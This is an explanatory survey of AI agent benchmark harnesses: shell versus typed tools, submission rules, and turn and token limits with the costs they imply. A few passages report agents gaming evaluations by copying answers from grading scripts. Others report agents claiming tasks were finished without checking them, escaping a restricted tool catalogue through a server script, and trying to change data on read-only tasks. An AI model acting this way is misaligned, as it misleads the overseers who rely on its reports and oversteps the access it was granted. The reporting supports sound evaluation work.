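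The 20 typed tools in APEX-Agents came with the benchmark, which avoids the problem of a home-made catalogue and makes it a better test for office work. The gain from bash there was 7.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 4.8 points for GPT-5.5. The comparison still isn't entirely neutral, because the typed-tools agent lacked code execution. Vidgen and colleagues designed the benchmark to give it to every agent, but Mak and colleagues reserved it for the interfaces with bash.

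The gain was also uneven. In task-by-task comparisons on APEX-Agents, bash scored higher in 220 cases and the typed tools in 144, with 596 ties. On TheAgentCompany, bash scored higher in 161 cases and lower in 15. Each agent attempted each task once, so some of these differences are due to chance.

Differences between interfaces were smallest in corporate law. A language model sorted the failed runs on APEX-Agents and found the same main faults under all five interfaces: the agent left out a requirement, misapplied a professional rule or definition, or gave a wrong number or format. A shell can find every clause that mentions termination, but the agent still has to understand what the clauses mean together.

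Failures on TheAgentCompany depended more on the interface. Agents with typed tools mostly failed by leaving the work incomplete or running into access errors, while agents with a shell most often failed by declaring the task finished without checking it.

### Adding a shell to an agent that uses the screen

Some agents use a computer by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shell helps such agents in *MYPCBENCH*. The benchmark is a Linux desktop that contains a fictional office manager's emails, bank transactions and other records, and is already logged in to 17 web applications. They ran four models on 184 personal-assistant tasks, with and without bash.

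| Model | Fully solved, screen only (%) | Fully solved, screen and bash (%) | Partial-credit score, screen only (%) | Partial-credit score, screen and bash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.9 | 29.3 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.5 | 19.0 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 10.3 | 7.6 | 39.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.3 | 2.7 | 20.2 | 7.0 |

GPT-5.5 fully solved ten more tasks, with one run per task. Jang and colleagues make no strong claim about any model except the smallest, which lost 13 points of partial credit. It kept mixing up the formats of the two tools and produced calls that the harness couldn't run.

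The gains for the larger models also depended on a short instruction to use the shell for reading and calculating, and the screen for carrying out the user's request. In a preliminary run without this instruction, GPT-5.5 scored about 24 points lower with bash than with the screen alone. It tended to find an answer through the shell and stop before doing the work on the screen. The grading contributed to the lower score, because a judge looked for evidence in the screenshots and the list of actions. In one run, a Claude model read a project board through 55 rounds of commands and failed because it never opened the three projects on the screen. Reading the board through the shell might have been enough for a user who only wanted the information.

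Some actions are hard to perform without a browser. ServiceNow lets an administrator temporarily act as another user, a feature that depends on the browser session. Bechard and colleagues' browser agents succeeded on 95% of the tasks that used this feature, and their terminal agents on none. Over all 729 tasks, adding a browser to the terminal agent raised Opus 4.6's success rate from 78.7% to 81.4%. Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 72.7% to 72.0%, and its cost more than tripled.

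### When permissions matter

The freedom that raises scores also lets an agent do things its developers didn't intend. During development, Mak and colleagues saw agents with a shell copying answers from TheAgentCompany's public grading scripts, or reading the files that described the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. The researchers blocked the copying and encrypted the files before the runs they reported. Any similar shortcut they missed would have inflated the scores of the interfaces with bash.

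With a fixed catalogue of tools, the company that deploys an agent approves every operation in advance. A payment tool can block amounts above a limit, and its log shows who received how much. A shell log is harder to audit because a single command can start a long script. Mak and colleagues therefore recommend bash where the company can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programmatic tool calling where its security rules require an approved list. In their results, scores are lower with the approved list than with bash, by 17 to 22 points on TheAgentCompany and 7 to 8 on APEX-Agents.

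Bechard and colleagues recommend limiting the account behind the agent, for example to read-only access, and routing requests through a proxy that holds the password and forwards only approved requests. In their ServiceNow runs with Sonnet 4.6, 97.3% of the terminal agent's calls used `curl`, a program that sends web requests. Blocking `curl` would achieve little, because the model could write a short script that does the same thing.

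They also found that a narrow catalogue of tools can give false assurance. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, no tool returned the data the agent needed, so the agent used one of its permitted tools to create a script on the server. The script ran with all the rights of the account, so this one tool let the agent bypass the limits of the catalogue.

Still, on tasks that asked only for information, the terminal agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs, compared with 2 of 466 for the agents with typed tools. One of these tasks asked for a news feed's access token, and three of the four models tried to replace it. These numbers are small, and neither research team tested deliberate attempts to mislead the agent, such as instructions hidden in a document.

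The two positions overlap, because a proxy that passes only approved requests is a fixed catalogue of operations enforced outside the sandbox. With such a proxy, an agent could keep a shell for calculations and file work but reach the company's systems only through approved operations. Mak and colleagues' test of bash plus typed tools doesn't show how well this would work, because on TheAgentCompany the shell could reach the company's services directly.

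## How a run ends: the submit action, turn limits and token caps

An agent's run ends when the agent submits its work or when the harness stops it at a limit on turns, tokens, time or money. The rules for both differ between benchmarks and affect scores. In AA-Briefcase, for example, an agent that finishes a report but runs out of turns before submitting it gets no credit.

### Handing in the work

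In LLM-in-Sandbox, Cheng and colleagues tell the agent to write only its answer to a text file and then call "finish", which takes no parameters. The harness therefore doesn't have to extract the answer from pages of working, and the same procedure suits a number, an essay or a list. In their published algorithm, though, the call ends the loop at once without checking that the file exists, so a misspelled file name leaves the harness with no answer to grade.

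In Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase, the "finish" call must include a short summary and the full path of every file the agent wants to submit. The harness checks that each path leads to an actual file, and rejects misspelled paths and folders. It doesn't check the file's contents, so an empty spreadsheet would be accepted and fail later, when the graders open it.

Mathematics allows a stricter kind of submission. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran several benchmarks at the UK AI Security Institute, including 12 problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The agent submits a Python function called `answer()`, which takes no arguments and returns a value of the type the problem specifies. The harness runs the function in a sandbox and passes the result to that problem's checking program.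 This program can accept any object with the required properties, while a comparison with a stored answer might reject a correct solution in an unexpected form.

The function has 30 seconds to run and the checking program has 120 seconds. A correct but slow method can therefore fail on submission. An agent can avoid this by doing the slow calculation in the shell beforehand and having the function return the result.

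In AutomationBench-AA, the agent carries out office workflows in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. It doesn't submit a document, and a program scores the run by inspecting the final state of the apps. The score is the percentage of objectives the agent completed, or zero if it violated any guardrail. A guardrail is a condition that holds at the start and must still hold at the end, such as a customer's record being unchanged. Once the agent has met all the objectives, further actions can lower its score but can't raise it.

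### Giving up on an impossible task

Some tasks can't be completed because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. In LLM-in-Sandbox, the agent uses the same "finish" call whether it has completed the task or can't continue, so the call alone doesn't show which happened.

Artificial Analysis provides a separate tool, `abandon_task_finish`, with a field for the reason. It can save a lot of computation, because an agent with 500 turns might otherwise use most of them looking for a file that doesn't exist. But it also makes giving up easier, so the instructions reserve the tool for impossible tasks and add, "Do not use it to escape difficulty."

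### Stopping without submitting

A model can also stop making tool calls and write an ordinary message, such as a summary of its progress. A chat user would read the message and reply, but nobody replies in a benchmark, so the harness needs a rule. The harness can treat the message as the answer, record a failure or send an automatic message asking the model to continue.

*PaperBench* (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours for each. In the standard harness, the agent could end its run whenever it chose. Of the six models tested, all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve.

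For three of the models, the researchers then tried a variant called IterativeAgent. They removed the submit tool so that the agent had to use all its allotted time. If the model wrote a message without a tool call, the harness prompted it to continue. The researchers also rewrote the prompts to encourage the model to work in small steps.

| Model | Score when the agent could end its run (%) | Score with IterativeAgent (%) |
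|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |

The two OpenAI models improved a great deal, while Claude got worse. Because the variant both prevented early submission and changed the prompts, the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to these differences. Claude had rarely stopped early, so it had little to gain from the first change, and *PaperBench* suggests that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better.

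More time helped much less. Letting o1 run for 36 hours instead of 12 raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%, and most of its progress came in the first hour. These models are now about two years old, so current ones may not share their tendency to stop early. But the much newer models that Mak and colleagues tested still often declared tasks finished without checking them.

Without a submit action, an agent that has finished its task must fill the remaining time, and it may spoil good work by continuing to change it.

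### Submissions that don't end the run

McFadyen and colleagues kept the submit action but let agents use it up to 999 times in a run. After each submission, the harness prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. In one condition, the harness also reported whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

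Without feedback, an agent could keep submitting the same answer until it had used millions of tokens, so the researchers added a repetition guard. When an agent makes at least three submissions in a row without running a command in between, another language model compares them, and the run ends if they all mean the same thing. On FrontierMath, the guard applies even if the agent runs calculations between submissions.

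The guard ended most of the runs without feedback:

| Benchmark | Token cap | Ended by repeated answers (%) | Ended by the token cap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 94.2 | 5.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 98.1 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.5 | 34.5 |

Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many fields, and HealthBench has medical conversations. The agents had no tools for either benchmark. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks. On mathematics and knowledge questions, the agents usually stopped producing new answers long before they used up their tokens.

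Terminal-Bench runs may exhaust their budgets more often because the tasks are longer and more interactive, but the guard's rule probably contributes too. A Terminal-Bench agent resets the guard's count by running any command between two submissions, which an agent without tools can't do.

The scoring was also more generous than usual because a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct. A user who receives several different answers without feedback doesn't know which one to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last submission, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

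### Limits on turns, time and money

A turn limit is easy to enforce and to explain to the agent, but turns vary greatly in size. Cheng and colleagues let most of their models write up to 65,536 tokens in a single response, so a turn can contain a one-line command or a text as long as a short book. The number of turns also depends on how a turn is defined. Artificial Analysis counts a model's message and all the tool calls in it as one turn, so opening five files takes one turn if the model makes all five calls in one message and five turns if it opens them one by one.

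A time limit reflects how long a user would have to wait. But the time includes delays at the model's provider, so the same model may complete fewer turns when the provider is busy. McFadyen and colleagues limited each response to 90 minutes and repeated any run that reached this limit, so that slow servers didn't lower the scores.

*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which used a simplified version of PaperBench, limited agents to one hour to save money. The limit was considered acceptable because PaperBench's agents had improved little after the first hour. This reasoning is sensible for similar models, but a one-hour limit would miss any progress a newer model could make in a second hour.

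A spending limit, such as SWE-agent's four dollars per task, covers everything the provider charges for. It suits a buyer who wants to know what a given sum will achieve, but it is a less stable measure of ability because a price cut lets the same model do more work under the same limit. Benchmarks sometimes combine several limits. McFadyen and colleagues report that the evaluation in the original paper on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, stopped agents at 50 turns or two dollars.

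### Two ways to count tokens

A token cap can limit either the length of the transcript or the cumulative tokens, which count the transcript again each time the model rereads it. In long runs the two totals differ so much that a reported cap is hard to interpret unless its publisher explains which one it limits.

Suppose an agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and each turn adds 1,000 tokens, counting both the model's response and the tool's output. After 100 turns, the transcript is 2,000 + 100 × 1,000 = 102,000 tokens long. The model has processed the prompt 100 times, for 200,000 tokens. It has processed the first turn's text 99 times, the second turn's 98 times and so on, which adds 1,000 × (99 + 98 + … + 1) = 4,950,000 tokens. The total is 5.15 million input tokens.

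| Turns | Transcript length | Input tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 65,000 |
| 50 | 52,000 | 1,325,000 |
| 100 | 102,000 | 5,150,000 |
| 500 | 502,000 | 125,750,000 |

The cumulative count also includes the model's output, but this adds little to the total. If the model writes 300 of the 1,000 new tokens in each turn, it writes only 30,000 tokens over 100 turns.

A cap of one million tokens would allow this agent 998 turns if it applied to the transcript, but only 43 if it applied to cumulative input. Raising the cumulative cap tenfold, to 10 million, would allow 139 turns, only about three times as many, because the model must reread a longer history on each additional turn.

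Cheng and colleagues cap the transcript, at 65,536 tokens in LLM-in-Sandbox, while McFadyen and colleagues cap cumulative tokens, at 10 million on FrontierMath. By the time the agent in the example reaches 65,536 tokens of transcript, it has completed 63 turns and processed about 2.1 million input tokens. The FrontierMath cap is therefore roughly five times as large in cumulative tokens, although the stated limits differ by a factor of about 150.

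### Caching changes the price but not the count

Providers charge less for input that they have already processed in an earlier call. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, calculate the cost of a run as

cost = U + c·C + p·O

where U is the number of uncached input tokens, C the number of cached input tokens and O the number of output tokens. The prices c and p are relative to an uncached input token. In the price lists that they cite, a cached token costs between 2.5% and 10% as much as an uncached one, and an output token costs five to six times as much.

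In the 100-turn example, the first call has 2,000 uncached tokens and each of the other 99 has 1,000, or 101,000 in total. The other 5,049,000 input tokens, or 98%, come from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input costs the same as about 606,000 uncached tokens, roughly 12% of what it would cost without caching.

The model's input is still 5.15 million tokens, so a cap on cumulative tokens stops the run at the same turn with or without caching. A spending cap, however, lets a cached run continue for much longer.

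Real runs have similar proportions. Yang, Dong and colleagues cite a collection of 8,058 sessions with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, in which 95.6% of input tokens came from the cache. They estimate that these cheap tokens still made up 61% of the total cost because there were so many.

### How compaction bends the curve

In GDPval-AA, a benchmark in which agents produce documents and other files for 44 occupations, context compaction works as follows:

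1. After each turn, the harness checks whether the history takes up more than 70% of the model's context window.
2. If so, it asks the model to summarise the state of the task, the completed work, the current files, the remaining steps and any other important context.
3. It deletes the earlier turns and keeps the original task and the summary.
4. The agent continues from this shorter history.

McFadyen and colleagues trigger compaction at 130,000 tokens, which is 65% of the smallest context window among their models.

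Compaction also slows the growth of the cumulative count. Suppose the agent from the example replaces its history with a 3,000-token summary after every 50 turns. The first 50 turns still use 1.3 million input tokens, but the next 50 use only about 1.5 million instead of 3.8 million. Over 200 turns, the agent uses about 5.9 million tokens, including the calls that produce the summaries, compared with 20.3 million without compaction. The count now grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns rather than to its square.

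Without compaction, the context window also limits how long a run can last. Artificial Analysis allows 500 steps in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and always shows the agent its full transcript. If each step added 1,000 tokens, a model with a window of 200,000 tokens would have to stop after 198 steps.

Shortening the history doesn't always save money, because the provider can reuse its earlier computation only up to the first change in the prompt. Yang, Dong and colleagues give a rule for when a deletion pays. If the agent deletes B tokens, S tokens follow the deleted passage and R calls remain, the deletion saves money when

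R·c·B > (1 − c)·S

The left side is the saving from no longer rereading the deleted text, and the right side is the extra cost of processing the text after it once at full price. Suppose an agent deletes an old output of 1,000 tokens that has 5,000 tokens after it, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The deletion adds a one-time cost equal to 4,500 uncached tokens and saves the equivalent of 100 on each later call, so it saves money only if more than 45 calls remain.

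The rule favours removing a large amount of text at once, as compaction does. But it assumes that the agent behaves the same way afterwards, and Yang, Dong and colleagues found that agents often take more steps after losing part of their history. In their programming experiments, with cached tokens at a tenth of the price, summaries raised the cost by 22% for Qwen3.6-27B and 28% for Qwen3-Coder. Summaries lowered the cost by 19% for Qwen3.8-27B, but the share of tasks it solved also fell by 7.8 percentage points.

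Those experiments show that compaction lets an agent continue its run, but with less information and sometimes at a higher price. They don't show what happens in office work or mathematics, where an agent may depend less on the exact text of earlier outputs.

### Which limit ends the run first

When a harness has several limits, one of them often makes another almost irrelevant. LLM-in-Sandbox usually caps the transcript at 65,536 tokens, so an agent can use all 100 turns only if it averages no more than about 655 tokens per turn, counting the model's reasoning, the command, the output and a share of the prompt.

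Typical turns seem to be longer than that. The models that did well in the sandbox averaged 12.6 turns per task, and Cheng and colleagues report average transcript lengths of 8,900 to 17,000 tokens for four of them. Dividing tokens by turns gives roughly 700 to 1,350 tokens per turn, though the two averages don't come from exactly the same runs. At 1,000 tokens per turn, the token cap would stop an agent after 63 turns, so the turn limit would mainly stop agents that take many very short turns.

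The average run stayed far below both limits. Even the weakest model, which tended to wander without using its tools effectively, averaged only 23.7 turns. However, these averages don't show how many runs reached a limit, and a higher limit could have changed the results of those runs.

For questions about long documents, Cheng and colleagues raised the cap to 131,072 tokens, or about 1,311 per turn over 100 turns. The documents for each question total about 100,000 tokens on average, so an agent that reads them in full instead of searching them uses most of its allowance, even if it spreads the reading over many turns.

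In the algorithm that Cheng and colleagues publish, the harness reads the answer file after the loop ends, even if the agent never called "finish". An agent that saves a provisional answer early can therefore still get credit if it reaches the turn limit. When they train models in the same sandbox, however, a run that exceeds its limits without submitting an answer earns a reward of zero.

### Current limits

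In November 2026, Artificial Analysis used the following limits for agents:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Limit | What the graders assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | workflows across business apps | 50 turns | final state of the apps |
| GDPval-AA | files for 44 occupations | 250 turns | submitted files |
| AA-Briefcase | office projects lasting several weeks | 500 turns | submitted files |
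| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific work at the command line | 1,000 steps and a time limit for each task | results of tests |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | programming | 500 turns and a time limit | changes to the code |

In FrontierCode, an agent that reaches the time limit can still get credit because the graders assess the code as the agent left it. In GDPval-AA, an agent that never calls "finish" fails the task, though the harness warns it as the limit approaches.

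The possible amount of computation varies more than the turn limits do. AA-Briefcase allows ten times as many turns as AutomationBench-AA. For the agent in the earlier example, this would mean about 95 times as many input tokens without compaction (126 million instead of 1.3 million).

Most runs probably end well before such limits, as the medians of about 7 to 14 calls in Mak and colleagues' office tasks suggest. Other tasks may need many more calls. A high limit adds expense mainly when an agent gets stuck, since an agent that finishes early never reaches it.

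### Converting turns and hours into tokens

McFadyen and colleagues converted the limits in published tests into cumulative tokens to compare them with their budgets. For each of their runs, they recorded how many tokens the agent had used by the time the published limit would have stopped it. They averaged these figures for each model, then took the median of the six models' averages.

Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro stop after 50 to 250 turns, which corresponds to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. The highest turn limit is five times the lowest but corresponds to 34 times as many tokens. If every turn added the same amount of text, it would correspond to at most about 25 times as many, so later turns probably added more text than earlier ones.

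Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. In tokens, the range is roughly 0.9 million to 7.3 million, an estimate that depends on how quickly the six models and their providers worked. A faster model could process more tokens in the same 15 minutes, so time limits, unlike token caps, favour fast models.

The research group Epoch AI states its FrontierMath limit in tokens, so no conversion was necessary. It allows one million tokens per run, ten times as many as in its earlier tests. McFadyen and colleagues set their caps far above most of these figures, and scores kept rising on some benchmarks but barely moved on others.

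### Five, ten and fifteen tool calls

*EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how a much smaller limit affects agents' performance on research questions. It has 102 episodes, most with four to six connected questions about figures and tables in scientific papers. The agent has tools to search the web, download papers, search their text and extract figures or tables. An episode counts as a success only if the agent answers every question correctly.

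The standard limit is 10 steps per question. An agent that uses them all without answering gets one more chance to review what it has found and give an answer. To measure the effect of the limit, Dong and colleagues allowed 5, 10 or 15 tool calls and kept everything else the same. With 10 calls instead of 5, all the models they tested succeeded more often, and far fewer failures came from running out of steps. Raising the limit from 10 to 15 hardly changed success rates.

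Dong and colleagues conclude that beyond a moderate limit, most failures come from misreading evidence or combining it wrongly, which more tool calls don't fix. The small number of failures that still occur at the limit supports this. But the benchmark's design also makes a plateau likely. The final question requires the agent to combine evidence from earlier in the episode, and the harness disables all tools when it tests this reuse, so a higher limit can't help the agent look anything up at that point.

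This matters because many episodes fail on the final question. GPT-5.2 answered 87.6% of the earlier questions correctly but only 59.4% of the final ones, and succeeded in 39.6% of the episodes. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues allowed tools on the final question, and success rates rose substantially. The plateau at 10 calls therefore applies to this benchmark's questions and rules, and gives little reason to expect that 10 calls are enough for research in general.

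The same limit is also tighter for some models than for others. For each episode, Dong and colleagues wrote a minimal sequence of tool calls that would lead to the answers. In successful episodes, GPT-5.2 made 1.3 times the minimum number of calls, while Grok-4.1 made about 3.1 times the minimum. A low limit penalises a model that takes many small steps, even if it would eventually find the answer.

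### What publications leave out

McFadyen and colleagues also surveyed how 61 sources reported limits for the seven benchmarks in their study. The sources included the papers that introduced the benchmarks, AI companies' model documentation and well-known leaderboards. Many gave a score without stating the conditions that produced it.

| Condition | Sources that didn't state it (%) |
|---|---|
| Turn limit | 93 |
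| Limit on cost | 93 |
| Time limit | 77 |
| Token budget | 69 |
| Number of independent runs per task | 56 |
| Number of submissions allowed per run | 46 |

Only four sources give information on turn limits, and one of them, the Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper, says it had no hard cap.

These percentages somewhat overstate the problem. A test that limits tokens may not need a turn limit, and a turn limit usually makes no sense when a model answers in a single response, as in most published tests on HealthBench. A source can therefore leave out several of the six conditions and still describe its test adequately.

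The missing token budgets are harder to excuse, because every model call uses tokens, with or without tools. Several companies gave none of the six conditions in their release announcements. In its announcements, Anthropic generally stated that it had used the default time limits for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Readers can look those up but can't work out from them how many turns or tokens the model used, because that also depends on how fast it ran.

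## How scores change as the budget grows

Unreported token budgets matter because on some benchmarks agents score more than ten percentage points higher with ten million tokens than with one million. On other benchmarks, the scores are nearly the same. The main evidence is the June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Six models on five benchmarks

The study compares three successive models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) with three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model used the same simple harness and worked on the same tasks from FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro.

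Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on its submissions and five times without. On HealthBench, the feedback was the number of points earned. Token caps ranged from 5 to 30 million cumulative per run, with context compaction.

Agents had a shell and Python for FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but no tools for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Results on the last two show the effects of longer thinking and repeated attempts, but not of sandboxes. Of the five, only FrontierMath combines a sandbox with a subject clearly outside programming.

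### How to read a budget curve

McFadyen and colleagues plot the average score against the number of tokens used. For run i, let sᵢ be the final credited score. On benchmarks with right and wrong answers, this is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. On HealthBench, it is the highest score of any submission. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The run's curve is then

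Sᵢ(t) = 0 if t < κᵢ, and Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if t ≥ κᵢ

and the published curve is the mean of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. Suppose three of four runs solve a task, after 300,000, 2 million and 6 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The curve is at 25% for a budget of one million tokens, 50% for two million and 75% for six million. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimate for every smaller budget.

The curves of McFadyen and colleagues can't fall as the budget grows, because a run keeps its credit even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. They therefore wouldn't show a loss of accuracy at larger budgets. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) compared three search agents on difficult web-research questions, and two became less accurate when the limit on tool calls was large.

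The left side of the curve also describes agents that were given a large budget but cut off early, and these may behave differently from agents that planned for a small one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, notes that scores from the two kinds of run are comparable only if an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. Someone with a day to finish a project will choose a different approach from someone with a week. METR considers the size of this effect unclear. If agents adapt well to small budgets, the curve understates their scores at those budgets and exaggerates the benefit of more tokens.

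### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares scores at the usual published budget with scores at the study's cap, averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the highest. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Tools | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
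|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | yes | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | no | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | no | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | yes | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | yes | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The FrontierMath set has only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is about 1.4 problems. McFadyen and colleagues report a margin of ±11.0 points, nearly as large as the gain. They also warn that newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. The result is good evidence that one million tokens is too few for some mathematics problems, but only a rough estimate of how much a larger budget raises scores.

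The gain on Terminal-Bench looks negligible because the comparison covers only a 37% increase in tokens. Relative to that increase, scores were rising almost as fast as on FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues ran a similar check on each curve between half the token cap and the full cap, and counted a curve as nearly flat if it rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models were still improving faster than that at 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, but had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens on HealthBench.

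On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off early, while those of the later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. A test that stops at one million tokens therefore underestimates the newer models more than the older ones.

### Why the July figures look larger

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience published in July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks (Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro). On "maths and academic tasks", represented by Humanity's Last Exam, it reports an improvement of about 22% from raising the budget to 5 million tokens. The June study had found gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the software benchmarks.

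Most of the discrepancy on software comes from the different starting budgets. The June comparison begins at 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, so it omits the agents' gains between one million tokens and those budgets. Both sets of figures can be right. Raising an evaluation's cap would improve scores a lot if the current cap is one million tokens, but only a little if it is already 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

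The starting point can't explain the 22% figure for Humanity's Last Exam. The June comparison starts lower, at 64,000 tokens, but the gain is smaller, at 11.9 points, or 15.5 in the runs with feedback. A score that never falls as the budget grows can't rise 22 points over only the last part of that range. If AISI used the same runs and models, the 22% must be a relative increase. The average score at the cap was 41.7%, so a 22% relative increase would be a rise of about 7.5 points, from about 34%. If the 25% for software is also relative, it corresponds to about 13 points.

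### Why the curves rise gradually and then flatten

In its security tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score, so each additional point requires more tokens than the last. If going from 1 to 2 million tokens adds four points, the next four require another 2 million tokens and the four after that another 4 million.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains the steady rise in average scores by looking at individual tasks. Successful runs of the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success rises fairly steeply around a certain budget, which differs from task to task. If ten tasks need 100,000, 200,000, 400,000 tokens and so on, each doubling of the budget adds one solved task, and the average score rises steadily even though no single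 task's success rate does.

The narrow spread also suggests that an agent builds on its earlier progress during a long run, rather than making a series of fresh guesses. If it simply retried with the same small chance of success each time, the slowest tenth of successes would take at least 22 times as many tokens as the fastest tenth.

A score curve can flatten because the agents have reached the limit of their ability or because they have stopped working. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes on AutoLab, a benchmark of research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent stopped by itself in 66% of runs, at a median of 32% of the available time. These early stops accounted for 28% of the curve's late flattening. The rest came from slower progress in the runs that continued.

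Agents often stopped when they could still have improved. Zheng and colleagues compared runs that ended early with runs of the same model on the same task that had similar scores at that point but kept working. By the deadline, the runs that kept working had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE, a software benchmark. Restarting the task whenever the agent quit would have raised an ordinary run's score by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE within the same time budget.

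This matters for the FrontierMath curves because the repetition guard ended nearly all the runs without feedback. A run that ends at two million tokens keeps its final score at every larger budget on the curve, though nobody knows what the agent would have done with the remaining eight million. An agent that keeps submitting the same answer probably has little left to try, but a different prompt or a fresh start might have led it to another method.

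### Several submissions in one run

The next table shows how much the share of solved tasks rose between the first submission in a run and the best. HealthBench awards partial credit, so its tasks count as solved when the score is above the median of 0.38.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain, without / with feedback |
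|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |

Counting the best answer can only raise the score, so the size of these gains is more informative than their direction. On FrontierMath, almost all the gain came from the first three submissions, which suggests that the agents had only a few distinct ideas per problem.

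Feedback clearly raised the eventual success rate on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, but the statistical test showed no clear effect on the other three benchmarks. The large gain on Humanity's Last Exam may partly reflect guessing, because a model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to limit this, but some of the remaining questions may still have only a few plausible answers. People asking real research questions have no answer key to provide such feedback, though it is more realistic for work that a program can check, such as code or formal proofs.

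Results on HealthBench improved by up to 15.7 points with repeated submissions but hardly at all with a larger budget. These findings are compatible because most of the benefit came within three submissions, and three short answers to a medical question may well fit in the usual 16,000 tokens. The calculations also differ, since one counts the conversations that pass a threshold and the other averages the full scores.

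When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell most on HealthBench, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that reached a correct solution tended to keep it. In a small trial, having a language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar loss in engineering tasks, where submitting the last attempt instead of the best lowered scores by about eight points. Their benchmarks score intermediate work, so a harness can identify the best version. A consulting report or legal memo has no such score, so the gain from more attempts depends on how well someone can choose between them.

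### One long run or ten short ones

A token budget can go to one long run or be split across several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with the full cap to ten independent runs with a tenth of the cap each. On FrontierMath, the caps were 10 million tokens for the single run and 1 million for each of the ten. The ten runs counted as a success if any of them found a correct answer.

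| Benchmark | One long run (%) | Ten short runs (%) | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |

Dividing the budget among several runs helped most on the two benchmarks without tools. Agents with a sandbox need many tokens to set up their work and make progress, so below several million tokens a single run did better. On FrontierMath, the advantage of ten runs was small even at the cap, and the three newest models did slightly worse with ten runs than with one long run. Across all five benchmarks, newer models tended to benefit less from dividing the budget.

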